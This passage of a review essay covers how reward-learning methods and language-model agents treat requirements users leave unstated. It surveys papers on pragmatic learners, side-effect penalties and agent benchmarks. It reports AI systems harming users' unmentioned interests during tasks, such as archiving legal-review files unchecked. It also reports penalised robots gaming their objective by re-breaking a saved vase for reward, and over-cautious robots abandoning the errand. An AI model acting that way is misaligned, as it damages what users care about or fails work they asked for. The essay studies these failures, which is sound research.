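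The gap between the two programs overstates the value of those earlier arrangements, because the better program also had a language model's general knowledge about where things go. Even so, a stray object, such as a mug left in the fridge, could mislead it.

Other recent work adds evidence about what people did. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) reconstructs recent actions from the heat and ultraviolet traces they leave behind. These might show whether anyone had been near the vase, though not what they thought of it. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) gives a language model several demonstrations of a person's past behaviour, along with the instruction and the surroundings. The model picks the relevant preference from a list of all the possible ones, so, like Alice's robot, it works only if somebody has already thought of that preference.

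An object's position can also have several explanations. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes four reasons for putting something somewhere: it fits there, it is easy to reach, it belongs with the things around it, or people would expect to find it there. An owner may keep an old jug on a high shelf because it is precious, or because nobody uses it.

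## How do reward-learning methods turn silence into indifference?

Learning from the state of a room does not use the wording of the owner's request. Other reward-learning methods start from a person's words, and two of them treat an omission as evidence that the person is indifferent to whatever they left out. Both methods did well in the games their designers used to test them.

### A penalty for whatever the teacher left out

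Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, wanted a program to learn from ordinary chat messages what people value. They built a game for two players, a teacher and a learner. The learner steers a robot around a level with 20 coloured shapes, five in each corner, and has eight seconds to collect some, which is only enough time to reach one corner. Each shape is worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher can see these values, and after each round the teacher can type whatever they like. A pair plays ten rounds, each on a new level.

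An object's value depends on its colour and shape. In one teacher's scheme, pink squares might be worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3, while in another teacher's scheme pink objects lose points. The researchers used 36 such schemes.

Their program keeps an estimated weight for each of the nine combinations of colour and shape. When a message arrives, it works out which objects the message is about and uses standard software to score how positive the message is, on a scale from −30 to 30. It then adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that

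score of the message = average weight of the objects it is about + random error

"The light-blue squares are high valued" scores 13 and is about blue squares. "Top left would have been better" is about the objects in that corner, and "Good job" is about whatever the learner has just collected.

Sumers and colleagues called this version the literal learner. Their pragmatic learner adds two habits, which they based on Grice's maxims:

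- If a message names something without praising or criticising it, such as "pink circles", the learner treats it as praise with a score of 15.
- After each update, the learner makes a second one to every feature that the first did not cover, as if the teacher had given those features a score of −30.

The second habit is to treat unmentioned features as unimportant. Sumers and colleagues justified this by the maxim of relation, reasoning that teachers mention what is relevant to the task, so features they leave out are not useful for making decisions.

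They then recruited 148 new people to teach the programs live. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network trained on earlier games between people | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The human figure comes from 104 earlier pairs. The learners in those pairs could also see their score after each round, which gave them information about the objects that the programs did not have. The pragmatic learner therefore came close to human performance with less information. Its estimated lead over the literal learner was 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9).

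The researchers never tested the two habits separately, so how much of that lead came from interpreting silence is unknown. Teachers often sent bare labels such as "top left". When a teacher recommends pink circles by writing only "pink circles", the literal learner scores the message as neutral and concludes that pink circles are worth about nothing. Correcting that error could explain much of the improvement by itself. In a separate test using only messages that described features, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 and the literal learner 40.6. Both habits should help with such messages, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed either.

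### A score of −30 is not indifference

The second habit's target is three times as bad as the worst object in the game. It would be zero if the habit simply applied the indifference reading.

Suppose the teacher's first message is the one about blue squares. The learner starts with every weight at zero and a standard deviation of 5. Each of the other eight weights falls to about −3.7 if −30 is the target for their total, or to about −26 if it is the target for their average. Sumers and colleagues describe the effect as a gradual decay, which fits −3.7 better. In both cases, the learner now predicts that collecting anything except blue squares will lose points, though the teacher has said nothing against the rest.

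This pessimism probably does little harm in the game, because a teacher who types one message is likely to name the best objects, and the others are worse by comparison. It makes less sense after a complaint such as "I think Yellow is bad." That message also lowers the weights of blue and pink objects, although most listeners would conclude that blue and pink were better.

A negative target could do real damage on an errand. A zero weight means the same thing whether the designer lists the feature as "the vase is intact" or "the vase is broken", but a negative weight does not. If the owner says "thanks for the box" without mentioning the vase, the second update teaches the robot to prefer a broken vase under the first wording and to protect the vase under the second, even though nothing about the owner has changed.

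### Swapping what the user did not mention

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training programs on human preferences. A person picks the better of two options, and the program adjusts its weights so that the chosen option scores higher. Developers have used this method to train robots and language models. Its weakness is that a choice between two mushrooms, for example, shows which one the person prefers but not why.

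Peng and colleagues therefore also asked people to say which option was better on each feature and to describe which features had mattered to their overall choice. The program treats every feature missing from that description as irrelevant. This inference is safer than it would be for a request, because the researchers had asked people what mattered.

The program then creates new comparisons by swapping the values of the irrelevant features and keeping the person's choice. In the paper's example, a user prefers ⟨0, 1⟩ to ⟨10, 2⟩ and says that the first feature, which might be how poisonous a mushroom is, mattered. Swapping the second values gives a new comparison in which ⟨0, 2⟩ is preferred to ⟨10, 1⟩.

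To see how this removes the second feature, let the weights be θ₁ and θ₂. The chosen option's lead is the difference between the two scores:

- original comparison: lead = −10θ₁ − θ₂
- invented comparison: lead = −10θ₁ + θ₂

The model gives the chosen option a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−lead)), and training adjusts the weights to make both choices probable. A nonzero θ₂ raises one lead and lowers the other by the same amount. If θ₁ is −0.1 and θ₂ is zero, both leads are 1 and both choices have a probability of 0.73, so their joint probability is 0.53. If θ₂ is 1 instead, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.88, and the joint probability falls to 0.44. Zero is the best value for θ₂ whatever the value of θ₁. Training therefore turns the user's silence about the second feature into a weight of zero, using a comparison that the user never made.

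### Mushrooms, flights and 36 people

The first test used simulated users who answered every question perfectly. Mushrooms had six features, such as colour, texture and smell, with three values each. All six features mattered to some users, three to others, and one to the rest. The full method, which combined the questions about features with the swapping, learned accurate weights from fewer comparisons than ordinary training on choices. This advantage was largest when few features mattered. Leaving out either part made the method slightly worse.

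This is partly because one answer can yield more new comparisons when more features are irrelevant. The program can swap any combination of the irrelevant features, so if five of the six are irrelevant, one answer yields up to 31 new comparisons. With three irrelevant features it yields up to seven, and with none it yields no new comparisons.

The formula for silence supports the same conclusion. If users mention each feature that matters with probability 0.90, and never mention one that doesn't, silence lowers the probability that a feature matters from 0.17 to 0.02 when one feature in six matters, and from 0.50 to 0.09 when three do. When all six matter and the learner's prior for each is therefore 1, silence should not change that probability, because any omission must be a mistake.

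The second test used real descriptions of flight preferences that other researchers had collected. Flights had eight features, including price, airline and number of stops. One person wrote "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", which mentions two of the eight. GPT-4, a language model, read each description and listed the features that mattered. Across 20 sets of preferences, the full method again needed fewer comparisons than ordinary training.

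These descriptions were probably incomplete. The weights were chosen at random from five values, only one of which was zero. If each value was equally likely, six or seven of the eight features would usually have mattered at least a little. The program must then have wrongly treated some unmentioned features as unimportant, but it still did better, perhaps because people tend to leave out the features that matter least.

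In the third test, 36 people compared mushrooms in three groups of 12. The first group only made choices, the second also stated a preference for every feature, and the third did both and described what mattered. The results for learning resembled those of the simulation. People who gave descriptions did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than those who only made choices. The second group did take longer, which is odd because the third had to do the same work and more. With 12 people per group, such differences may be due to chance, and the study is too small to show that descriptions require no extra effort.

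### The toxic answer

The swapping method has two variants. The general variant treats a feature the user leaves out as irrelevant whatever its value, so the program can give it any value. The cautious variant treats the feature as irrelevant only for the values in the two options the user sees, so the program can only exchange those values between the options. Peng and colleagues chose the cautious variant and left comparing the two for later work.

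The difference would matter for a chatbot. Suppose a user compares two inoffensive answers, prefers the shorter one, and says that length was what mattered. The user does not mention toxicity, since neither answer is toxic. These are the comparisons each variant would train on:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | General variant | Cautious variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, inoffensive | Long, inoffensive | Yes (the user's choice) | Yes (the user's choice) |
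| Short, inoffensive | Long, toxic | Yes | No |
| Short, toxic | Long, toxic | Yes | No |
| Short, toxic | Long, inoffensive | Yes | No |

Nearly every user would disagree with the last row. The general variant teaches the chatbot to prefer a short toxic answer to a long inoffensive one, and the four comparisons together push the weight on toxicity towards zero. In the cautious variant, swapping one inoffensive value for another changes nothing, so the program creates no new example.

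The cautious variant is better because it accounts for the mention rate, though without calculating it. A user comparing two inoffensive answers has no reason to bring up toxicity, so their silence is almost no evidence that they don't care about it. If one of the answers were toxic, most users would mention it, so silence would be some evidence of indifference.

The cautious variant can still go wrong when the options differ in a feature the user didn't mention. Suppose the short answer is polite and the long one is slightly rude, and the user says only "it's shorter" because everyone can see that rudeness is bad. The variant swaps which answer is polite and teaches the chatbot that a short rude answer beats a long polite one. Even when it creates no false example, it does not teach the chatbot that toxicity is bad, so the weight on toxicity has to come from other training data. *Pragmatic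 Feature Preferences* mentions toxicity only as an example of a feature that would be hard to swap in text, and none of its experiments included a feature of this kind.

### Why the games suit the indifference reading

In all three games, the designers had already listed everything a player could care about. The list had nine kinds of object in one game, six features of a mushroom in another and eight features of a flight in the third. Each list was short enough for a teacher to cover the important parts in a message or two.

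The preferences were also arbitrary. Nobody can guess whether pink squares or yellow circles are worth more, so teachers had to say which. The 36 people in the mushroom study followed a scoring rule from the researchers rather than their own tastes. Arbitrary preferences like these keep the prior low or moderate and the mention rate high, as with the colour of the mug.

Finally, the games left out concerns that people share. The mushrooms in the game differed only in how tasty they were, whereas a real forager would care more about poison than about smell, but might never say so to a companion who knows about mushrooms. A method can score well on such a task without being tested on a feature like the vase, so these results support reading silence as indifference only where people's preferences are hard to guess.

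### Letting a language model choose the features

A robot with a camera takes in everything in the room rather than a short list of features. If it learns from only a few demonstrations, it may pick up accidental patterns, such as turning left whenever there is an apple on the table. Researchers have tried to prevent this by asking a language model which features an instruction makes relevant. The model's training data includes a lot of text about vases, so it might also supply the common sense that the instruction omits.

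Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, gave GPT-4 an instruction and asked, one object type or colour at a time, whether the target object could have that type or colour. The program then blanked out everything irrelevant in the robot's view, and the robot learned from demonstrations using what was left. In 13 simulated tasks, such as "Bring me something to drink water out of", the robot needed fewer demonstrations than with ordinary imitation learning. The method also took people much less time than choosing the features by hand.

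If the instruction is "bring me the box", GPT-4 has to decide whether the target could be a vase. It will correctly answer no, and the vase will be removed from what the robot sees. This goes further than giving the vase a weight of zero, because a robot that cannot see the vase can't learn to avoid it from later demonstrations. The fault lies in the question, which asks only about the target and gives GPT-4 no chance to mention hazards. Two of the 13 tasks did include an obstacle, but their instructions named it, as in "Sweep the block without touching the pan", so the tests never showed what happens to an unmentioned hazard.

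Peng and colleagues also tried giving the robot the full picture alongside the blanked one. In tests with changed colours or added objects, both versions worked better than ordinary imitation. A designer could therefore keep the vase in view without losing the improvement over ordinary imitation.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to judge which features of a scene are relevant to an instruction. A robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene, including the position and tilt of the robot's hand. GPT-4o marks each number as relevant or not. For "Stay away from the laptop", the correct answer in the paper's example keeps only the positions of the hand and the laptop. The tilt of the hand counts as irrelevant, so the instruction gives the robot no reason to keep the coffee in the mug.

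Their method doesn't delete the irrelevant numbers, though. It adds a penalty during training:

total loss = failure to explain the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when irrelevant numbers change

The program adds random noise to each irrelevant number and measures how much the reward changes, and λ sets how much this change counts. This pushes the robot towards indifference without guaranteeing it. If people always keep the mug upright, and the program cannot explain their movements without using tilt, the first term can outweigh the second and the robot can still learn a reward that depends on tilt.

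This soft version handled the language model's mistakes much better than a version that set irrelevant numbers to zero. On average, a method that used the instruction but marked no numbers as irrelevant needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the soft version. The soft version also did best with a real robot arm, for which two experts had recorded 1,200 demonstrations.

The tests still assumed that users didn't care about features they hadn't mentioned. Each simulated user liked, disliked or ignored each of five things, including the mug's orientation. A user whose only preference was to avoid the laptop therefore did not mind spilled coffee. With clear instructions, GPT-4o kept every number that counted as relevant, but about a fifth of what it kept counted as irrelevant. If it had kept the mug's tilt for that user because coffee can spill, the scoring would have counted this as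 an error.

### Recovering what the instruction left out

Some of the same researchers addressed this weakness in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024). They point out that the earlier method ignores a drill or a laptop on the floor unless the instruction says to avoid electronics.

One new method looks for differences in behaviour that the instruction doesn't explain. Someone showing a robot how to throw away a can might walk straight over a shirt but go around a drill. The program gives GPT-4 descriptions of both scenes and prompts it for a preference that could have caused the difference. If the answer is avoiding electronics, the program keeps electronics in the robot's view from then on. If GPT-4's confidence is too low, the program asks the user.

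A walking robot trained this way went around a laptop, although its demonstrations had included only a drill. In simulation, the researchers tested nine unstated preferences, such as sweeping up food without bringing it near a hot stove or a knife. The new method tended to succeed more often than the earlier one, but the improvement was statistically reliable in only four of the nine tasks.

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that compares a person's demonstration with the path the robot would have chosen. GPT-4o names one feature that could explain the difference, and the program adds it to its list of features and recalculates their weights. The method repeats these steps until the robot's path resembles the person's.

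Both methods can find an important feature that nobody mentioned, but only if the person's behaviour reveals it. The robot that learned from Alice's room had the same limit.

A language model's general knowledge doesn't have that limit. For comparison, Peng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to propose the features and their weights from a description of the task and the surroundings, without a demonstration. In the table, a score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst. The robot's destination differs from the one in the demonstration.

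| What mattered | Demonstration and language model | Language model alone | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a stove | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Avoiding lava | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Keeping a mug away from a laptop | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Keeping the mug upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Keeping the mug away from a person | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

Of all the results in these papers, those in the third column come closest to testing the taken-for-granted reading. With the stove and the lava, the language model alone closed about half the gap between a random path and the best one, and with the person it did as well as the full method. The mug is a less clean test because the researchers' prompt for the robot arm described the cup as fragile and at risk of slipping.

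Without a demonstration, the language model also proposed many features irrelevant to the task, so the researchers preferred to start from one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may select features better. But Peng and colleagues note that their method works only when the model's predictions match what the person wants. Most people's wishes about stoves and lava are easy to predict, but a language model can't predict which old jug is an heirloom.

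## What happens when a learner ignores something the instructor took for granted?

A learner that gives an unmentioned feature a weight of zero will sacrifice it for any gain. In the errand, the robot would break the vase to save a hundredth of a second, because its reward function has no penalty for breaking it.

### Trading away what nobody mentioned

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on it. If the world ever settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its lowest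 possible level.

To prove this, suppose an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum in the final state. The robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a household robot can work 10 hours a week, and that x hours of cleaning and y hours of gardening are worth √x + √y to its owner. At the moment it cleans for two hours, gardens for five and stands idle for three. The owner asks it to get the house as clean as possible and takes it for granted that the gardening will continue. The robot counts only the cleaning, and uses its idle hours for extra cleaning first.

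| Stage | Cleaning (x) | Gardening (y) | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 5 | 3.65 |
| No idle hours left | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Gardening cut to two hours | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Gardening cut to one hour | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The instruction works well at first, but the owner ends up worse off than if they had said nothing. Each extra hour of cleaning is an improvement by the robot's objective. The owner loses only 0.02 when the first hour moves from gardening to cleaning, but 0.84 when the last one does. An owner who checked when one hour of gardening remained would still be better off than at the start, and might conclude that the robot had understood.

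The robot could avoid much of this loss by guessing a weight for gardening, even one that is too low, instead of using zero. If it gave gardening half its true weight, it would stop at eight hours of cleaning and two of gardening, worth 4.24 in total. With a fifth of the true weight, it would finish at 3.72, slightly above the start.

### When does the owner end up worse off?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that reducing an attribute to its minimum isn't always harmful. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be as large as you like. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough. Gardening can't fall below zero hours, so the owner's value never drops below 3.16.

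Their example is a content recommendation service whose value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. Community well-being, in particular, would be extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises these two attributes, total value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. In this example, optimising any two of the four attributes eventually leaves total value below its starting level.

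In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the main theorem's condition on the person's values is too weak to guarantee any loss unless the unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. He also argues that the condition is too strong, because it excludes people for whom there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though an incomplete objective can harm them too.

Neth's simpler condition is that some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. The garden example meets this condition because the best outcome without gardening is worth 3.16 to the owner, while the present is worth 3.65. If the robot had started with two hours of each, worth 2.83, the same neglect would have left the owner better off than before, though well short of the peak. Neth thinks the condition is often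 plausible because there is usually some reason for the way things are. Shah and colleagues relied on a similar idea when they treated an intact vase as evidence that people had taken care of it.

Both arguments concern the long run, and neither shows how soon the harm arrives. They also assume that giving up a little of one attribute always allows more of another. This is reasonable for time, money or storage space, but less so for a house full of separate objects. Breaking a vase in a locked cupboard would not help a robot bring the box any sooner, so even a robot that gives vases no weight has no reason to break that one. NeurIPS's summary of the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was positive overall but listed the theorem's relevance to current real-world settings as one concern.

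If the robot could hold every unmentioned attribute at its present level, any gain on a suitably chosen objective would also benefit the owner. The robot in the example would still garden for five hours, fill its idle time with cleaning and stop at the peak. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell caution that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

### Agents that did not look

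A language-model agent, which carries out requests by operating software, could use its general knowledge to fill in much of what a user leaves out. In February 2026, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter reported how well 16 models filled in such gaps in 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone.

The agent receives a short request and a list of apps and settings that it can inspect or change. It doesn't receive the rules for how the apps and settings interact, or the requirements the user left unstated. One language model simulates the phone, and another checks the outcome against at least three criteria, all of which the agent must meet to pass.

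GPT-5.2-pro did best, passing 48.3% of the scenarios and meeting 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario. The weakest model, the small Gemma 3n E4B, passed 4.9%. These are the pass rates for four of the stronger models in each category:

| What the user left unsaid | Scenarios | GPT-5.2-pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goal that depends on the situation, such as letting emergency calls through | 70 | 51.4% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 45.7% |
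| Avoiding irreversible damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file | 56 | 48.2% | 48.2% | 50.0% | 35.7% |
| Privacy, such as removing internal comments before forwarding emails | 46 | 47.8% | 43.5% | 41.3% | 30.4% |
| Accessibility, such as larger text for a user with poor sight | 33 | 42.4% | 48.5% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| All scenarios | 205 | 48.3% | 44.9% | 39.5% | 38.5% |

With so few scenarios in each category, small differences between models mean little. Even the overall rates have a margin of error of six or seven points.

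Sirdeshmukh and Wetter then studied 156 attempts in which an agent met some of the criteria but not all. They found three common patterns. In one, the agent acted without checking its environment. For example, a user wanted captions during a lecture, and most agents turned them on in the phone's settings. But the sound was going to an Apple TV with its own caption settings, which a single query would have revealed. Eight models made this kind of mistake, in 73% of the scenarios that involved playing something on another device.

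Agents also turned on a feature without adjusting the settings it depends on. Two colleagues wanted to listen to a podcast on one pair of earphones, with one earbud each. In 89% of attempts, agents turned on mono audio, which sends the full sound to both earbuds. Only 11% also centred the left-right balance. Without that change, one colleague would hear the podcast much more quietly than the other.

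In the remaining pattern, agents left a temporary change in place. In one case, a user wanted less motion on the screen while editing a video, and the calendar showed that the session would end in two hours. Agents changed the setting for the whole phone and made no plan to change it back. They omitted such a plan in 64% of requests that implied a time limit.

The case closest to the vase involved archiving old documents. Some were labeled as pending legal review, and the user presumably expected the agent to leave those alone. In 68% of attempts, agents did not check the labels and archived those files with the rest.

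These agents did not know the legal files existed, so they had not judged them unimportant. A better estimate of what users care about would have helped only if it also prompted the agents to check for such files.

### How much the pass rates show

The pass rates are a poor guide to how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected difficult scenarios. A program revised each draft until a model failed it or the program reached a revision limit. The researchers then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less and at least one met every criterion. The second requirement ensures that every scenario is solvable.

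The agents also could not ask the user questions. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose this rule to match background tasks where interruptions are unwelcome, but a human assistant with doubts about the legal files would probably ask.

The researchers decided what users would take for granted. Two independent experts had to agree with them on each scenario, but the researchers acknowledge that these expectations may not hold across cultures and age groups. Some scenarios also tested product knowledge. In one, the agent had to know that the phone couldn't caption speech in Swahili and that British English was the right substitute for a user in Kenya.

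All four categories concern requirements that an agent might miss, so the pass rate is a poor measure of how often an agent invents a requirement. In the earphones scenario, an agent passes if, at the end, the right earphones are connected, mono audio is on, the balance is centred and the podcast is playing. An agent that also changed the phone's volume for no reason would still pass. The user might even have set the balance off-centre deliberately, if they hear less well in one ear.

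Developers have since released newer models, and these results don't show how well those would perform. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed only 20.5% and 33.7%. More reasoning time didn't reliably help either. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate by 1.5 points and lowered GPT-5's by 3.4.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. The user left this out because it is too obvious to mention.

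Unlike keeping the vase intact, the missing requirement is necessary for the task itself. A robot that breaks the vase still delivers the box, but a person who walks to the car wash can't do what they set out to do. The model doesn't need to know the user's other wishes, so the car wash question should be easier than the robot's errand.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a version with a distance of 100 metres, with 20 attempts for each set of instructions.

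| What the model received besides the question | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| An instruction to act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| The adviser role and facts about the user, including that the car was in the driveway | 30% |
| The adviser role and an instruction to state the situation, task, action and result | 85% |
| The role, the facts and the instruction to state the task | 95% |

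Stating the task helped the model more than receiving the facts did. In the fourth row, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

The model knew the relevant fact. When Jo asked "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", it corrected itself in 19 of the 20 attempts that had begun with the bare question. This was a leading question, so the result shows little more than that the model could use the fact once someone had pointed to it. One answer recommended walking and added, "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive".

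In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same instruction to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 attempts. When Jo placed the instruction inside the much longer prompt of a real interview-coaching product, the model answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and six of 20 with another. The longer prompt also told the model to lead with specifics, which may have led it to answer before reasoning. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car needed to be at the car wash. Jo did not test the newer model with the bare question, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have accounted for that requirement without the instruction.

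### A requirement that counts, but not enough

A model that recommends walking might have missed the requirement entirely, or given it too little weight. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, found a way to tell these apart. They used seven models whose internal probabilities researchers can inspect, and measured how strongly each one favoured walking:

score = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

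A positive score indicates a preference for walking. The questions were about going to a car wash 100 metres away, buying petrol 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre 80 metres away, each in six wordings. Driving was the correct answer to all 18. A further test varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a coffee shop, where no car is needed.

| Model | Correct answers, out of 18 | Shortest tested distance at which it favours driving to the car wash | The same for the coffee shop |
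|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 3 km | Never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16 | 10 m | 500 m |

Six of the seven models together gave only nine correct answers out of 108, none of them about the car wash. But every model switched to driving at a shorter distance for the car wash than for the coffee shop, so the need for the car had some influence on their answers.

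If the requirement had settled the question, the score would have favoured driving at every distance. Instead, it fell with distance in much the same way for both destinations, and was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount:

score for the car wash ≈ score for the coffee shop − a constant

In effect, the models treated an essential requirement as one consideration among several, and at short distances the convenience of walking outweighed it. A reward function that adds up weighted features can fail in the same way if it gives an essential feature too little weight.

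GPT-OSS-120B did well because it had only a slight preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, where it favoured walking by odds of about 2.5 to 1. The requirement therefore needed only a modest effect to change its answer. On the 18 questions alone, the model would have seemed to understand the requirement.

The wording of the question may partly explain the mistake. By Grice's maxim of relation, someone who mentions the distance presumably thinks it matters, and someone who asks whether to walk or drive presumably thinks both would work. Neither assumption holds here, so a listener who trusts the speaker's choice of details can give more weight to an irrelevant detail than to an unstated requirement.

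Another test by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. They wrote 19 scenarios in which a detail such as a short distance or a low price pointed to the wrong answer, and varied how strong the detail was. Across 14 models, average accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong detail to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one.

### Have newer models stopped making the mistake?

Li and colleagues also tested versions of ten models available in July 2026 on 100 new scenarios with a hidden requirement. They paired each scenario with a nearly identical one in which the requirement no longer applied, for example by changing a couch to a lamp, which a person can carry. People had agreed on the right choice for both versions.

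When the requirement applied, the five models that best distinguished the paired versions missed it in at most 4% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 never missed it. The ten models still did worst when something had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. They answered 73% of those scenarios correctly, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of requirement, and GPT-5.4 answered 47% correctly. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving 46% of the time on average.

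Some of the correct answers may have come from a general preference for the cautious option, because all ten models also chose it in some scenarios that no longer called for it. The paired scenarios also cast doubt on prompts as a general solution. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, including one that, like Jo's, asked the model to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model reliably helped the model tell the paired versions apart, and the improvement was only four percentage points.

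Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested still newer models on 1,145 requests that cannot succeed as written. A user might plan to carry water in a slotted spoon or use a lighter 50 metres under water. Each request comes with numbers that invite the model to start calculating. A model succeeds if it identifies the problem and declines to produce a plan. These are results for four of the 12 models:

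| Model | Identified the problem and declined | Noticed the problem but complied | Complied without raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 59.0% |

Models fell into the trap more often when a request contained more irrelevant numbers. GLM-5.1 detected the problem in many of the requests it went on to fulfil, so failure to detect it can't explain all the failures. In cases where models had detected the problem but complied anyway, Wu and colleagues asked for the relevant fact without the misleading task, and the models could often supply it.

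The failure rates are high partly because Wu and colleagues favoured requests that a strong model had already failed. They also report that simple prompts greatly reduced the failures. But every request in their collection contains a trap, so a model that treated every request as suspect would get a perfect score.

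## What happens when a learner protects something the instructor did not care about?

A learner that treats every request as suspect makes the opposite mistake. Suppose an empty carton meant for recycling stands where the vase stood. A robot that protects the carton takes the detour unnecessarily. If there is no detour, it leaves the carton in place and doesn't do the errand, which was worth 9 points to the owner.

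### Penalties for changing anything

Around 2018, researchers began building this kind of caution into robots' objectives. Their methods keep the stated reward and subtract a penalty for the robot's effects on everything else, whether or not anyone has mentioned it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the general form as

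reward for a step = stated reward − β × d

Here d measures how far the room has moved from a comparison state, and β sets how much this counts.

The simplest state to compare against is the room as the robot found it, but rooms also change by themselves. In one test grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Two versions of the penalty led the robot to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be a permanent change. Comparing the room with what would have happened without the robot led some robots to collect a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt, then put it back on the belt to break, since it would have broken without them. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both mistakes.

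The measure d matters as well. If it records only whether the robot could restore the comparison state, breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, the average loss of access to all the states the room could be in:

d = (1/N) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0)

N is the number of possible states, x is the present state and b is the comparison state. R(x; y) measures how easily the robot can get from x to y, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Σ adds up the losses over every state y.

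Suppose a room contains a vase and a carton, each either whole or ruined, which makes four states. A state counts as 1 if the robot can reach it at all and 0 if it can't. The robot can reach all four states while both objects are whole, but only two after ruining either one, so d is 2/4 = 0.5 for either object. If one of them blocks the only path to the box, delivering scores 9 − 0.5β and staying put scores 0. The robot therefore ruins whichever object is in the way when β is 10 and spares it when β is 20, and no value of β makes it ruin the carton but spare the vase.

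Giving some states more weight than others would help, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning these weights from human feedback. The learner would then need to find out which states matter, because the instructor left that out.

The penalty allows for damage that a task requires. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, but a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. A change that the owner wants but hasn't mentioned earns the robot no reward to offset the penalty, so the penalised robots let Alice's toy train run out of power.

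Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalised changes in what the robot could achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot a set of extra reward functions and works out how much each action would change its ability to earn them:

reward for a step = stated reward − λ × (total change in what it could earn) / (total it could earn after doing nothing)

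In their test grids, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. The robot can then earn nothing more from the extra reward functions, so the fraction equals 1 and the net reward is 1 − λ. At the usual λ of 0.67, the robot still gains 0.33 by finishing, so it does. If λ is above 1, it never finishes.

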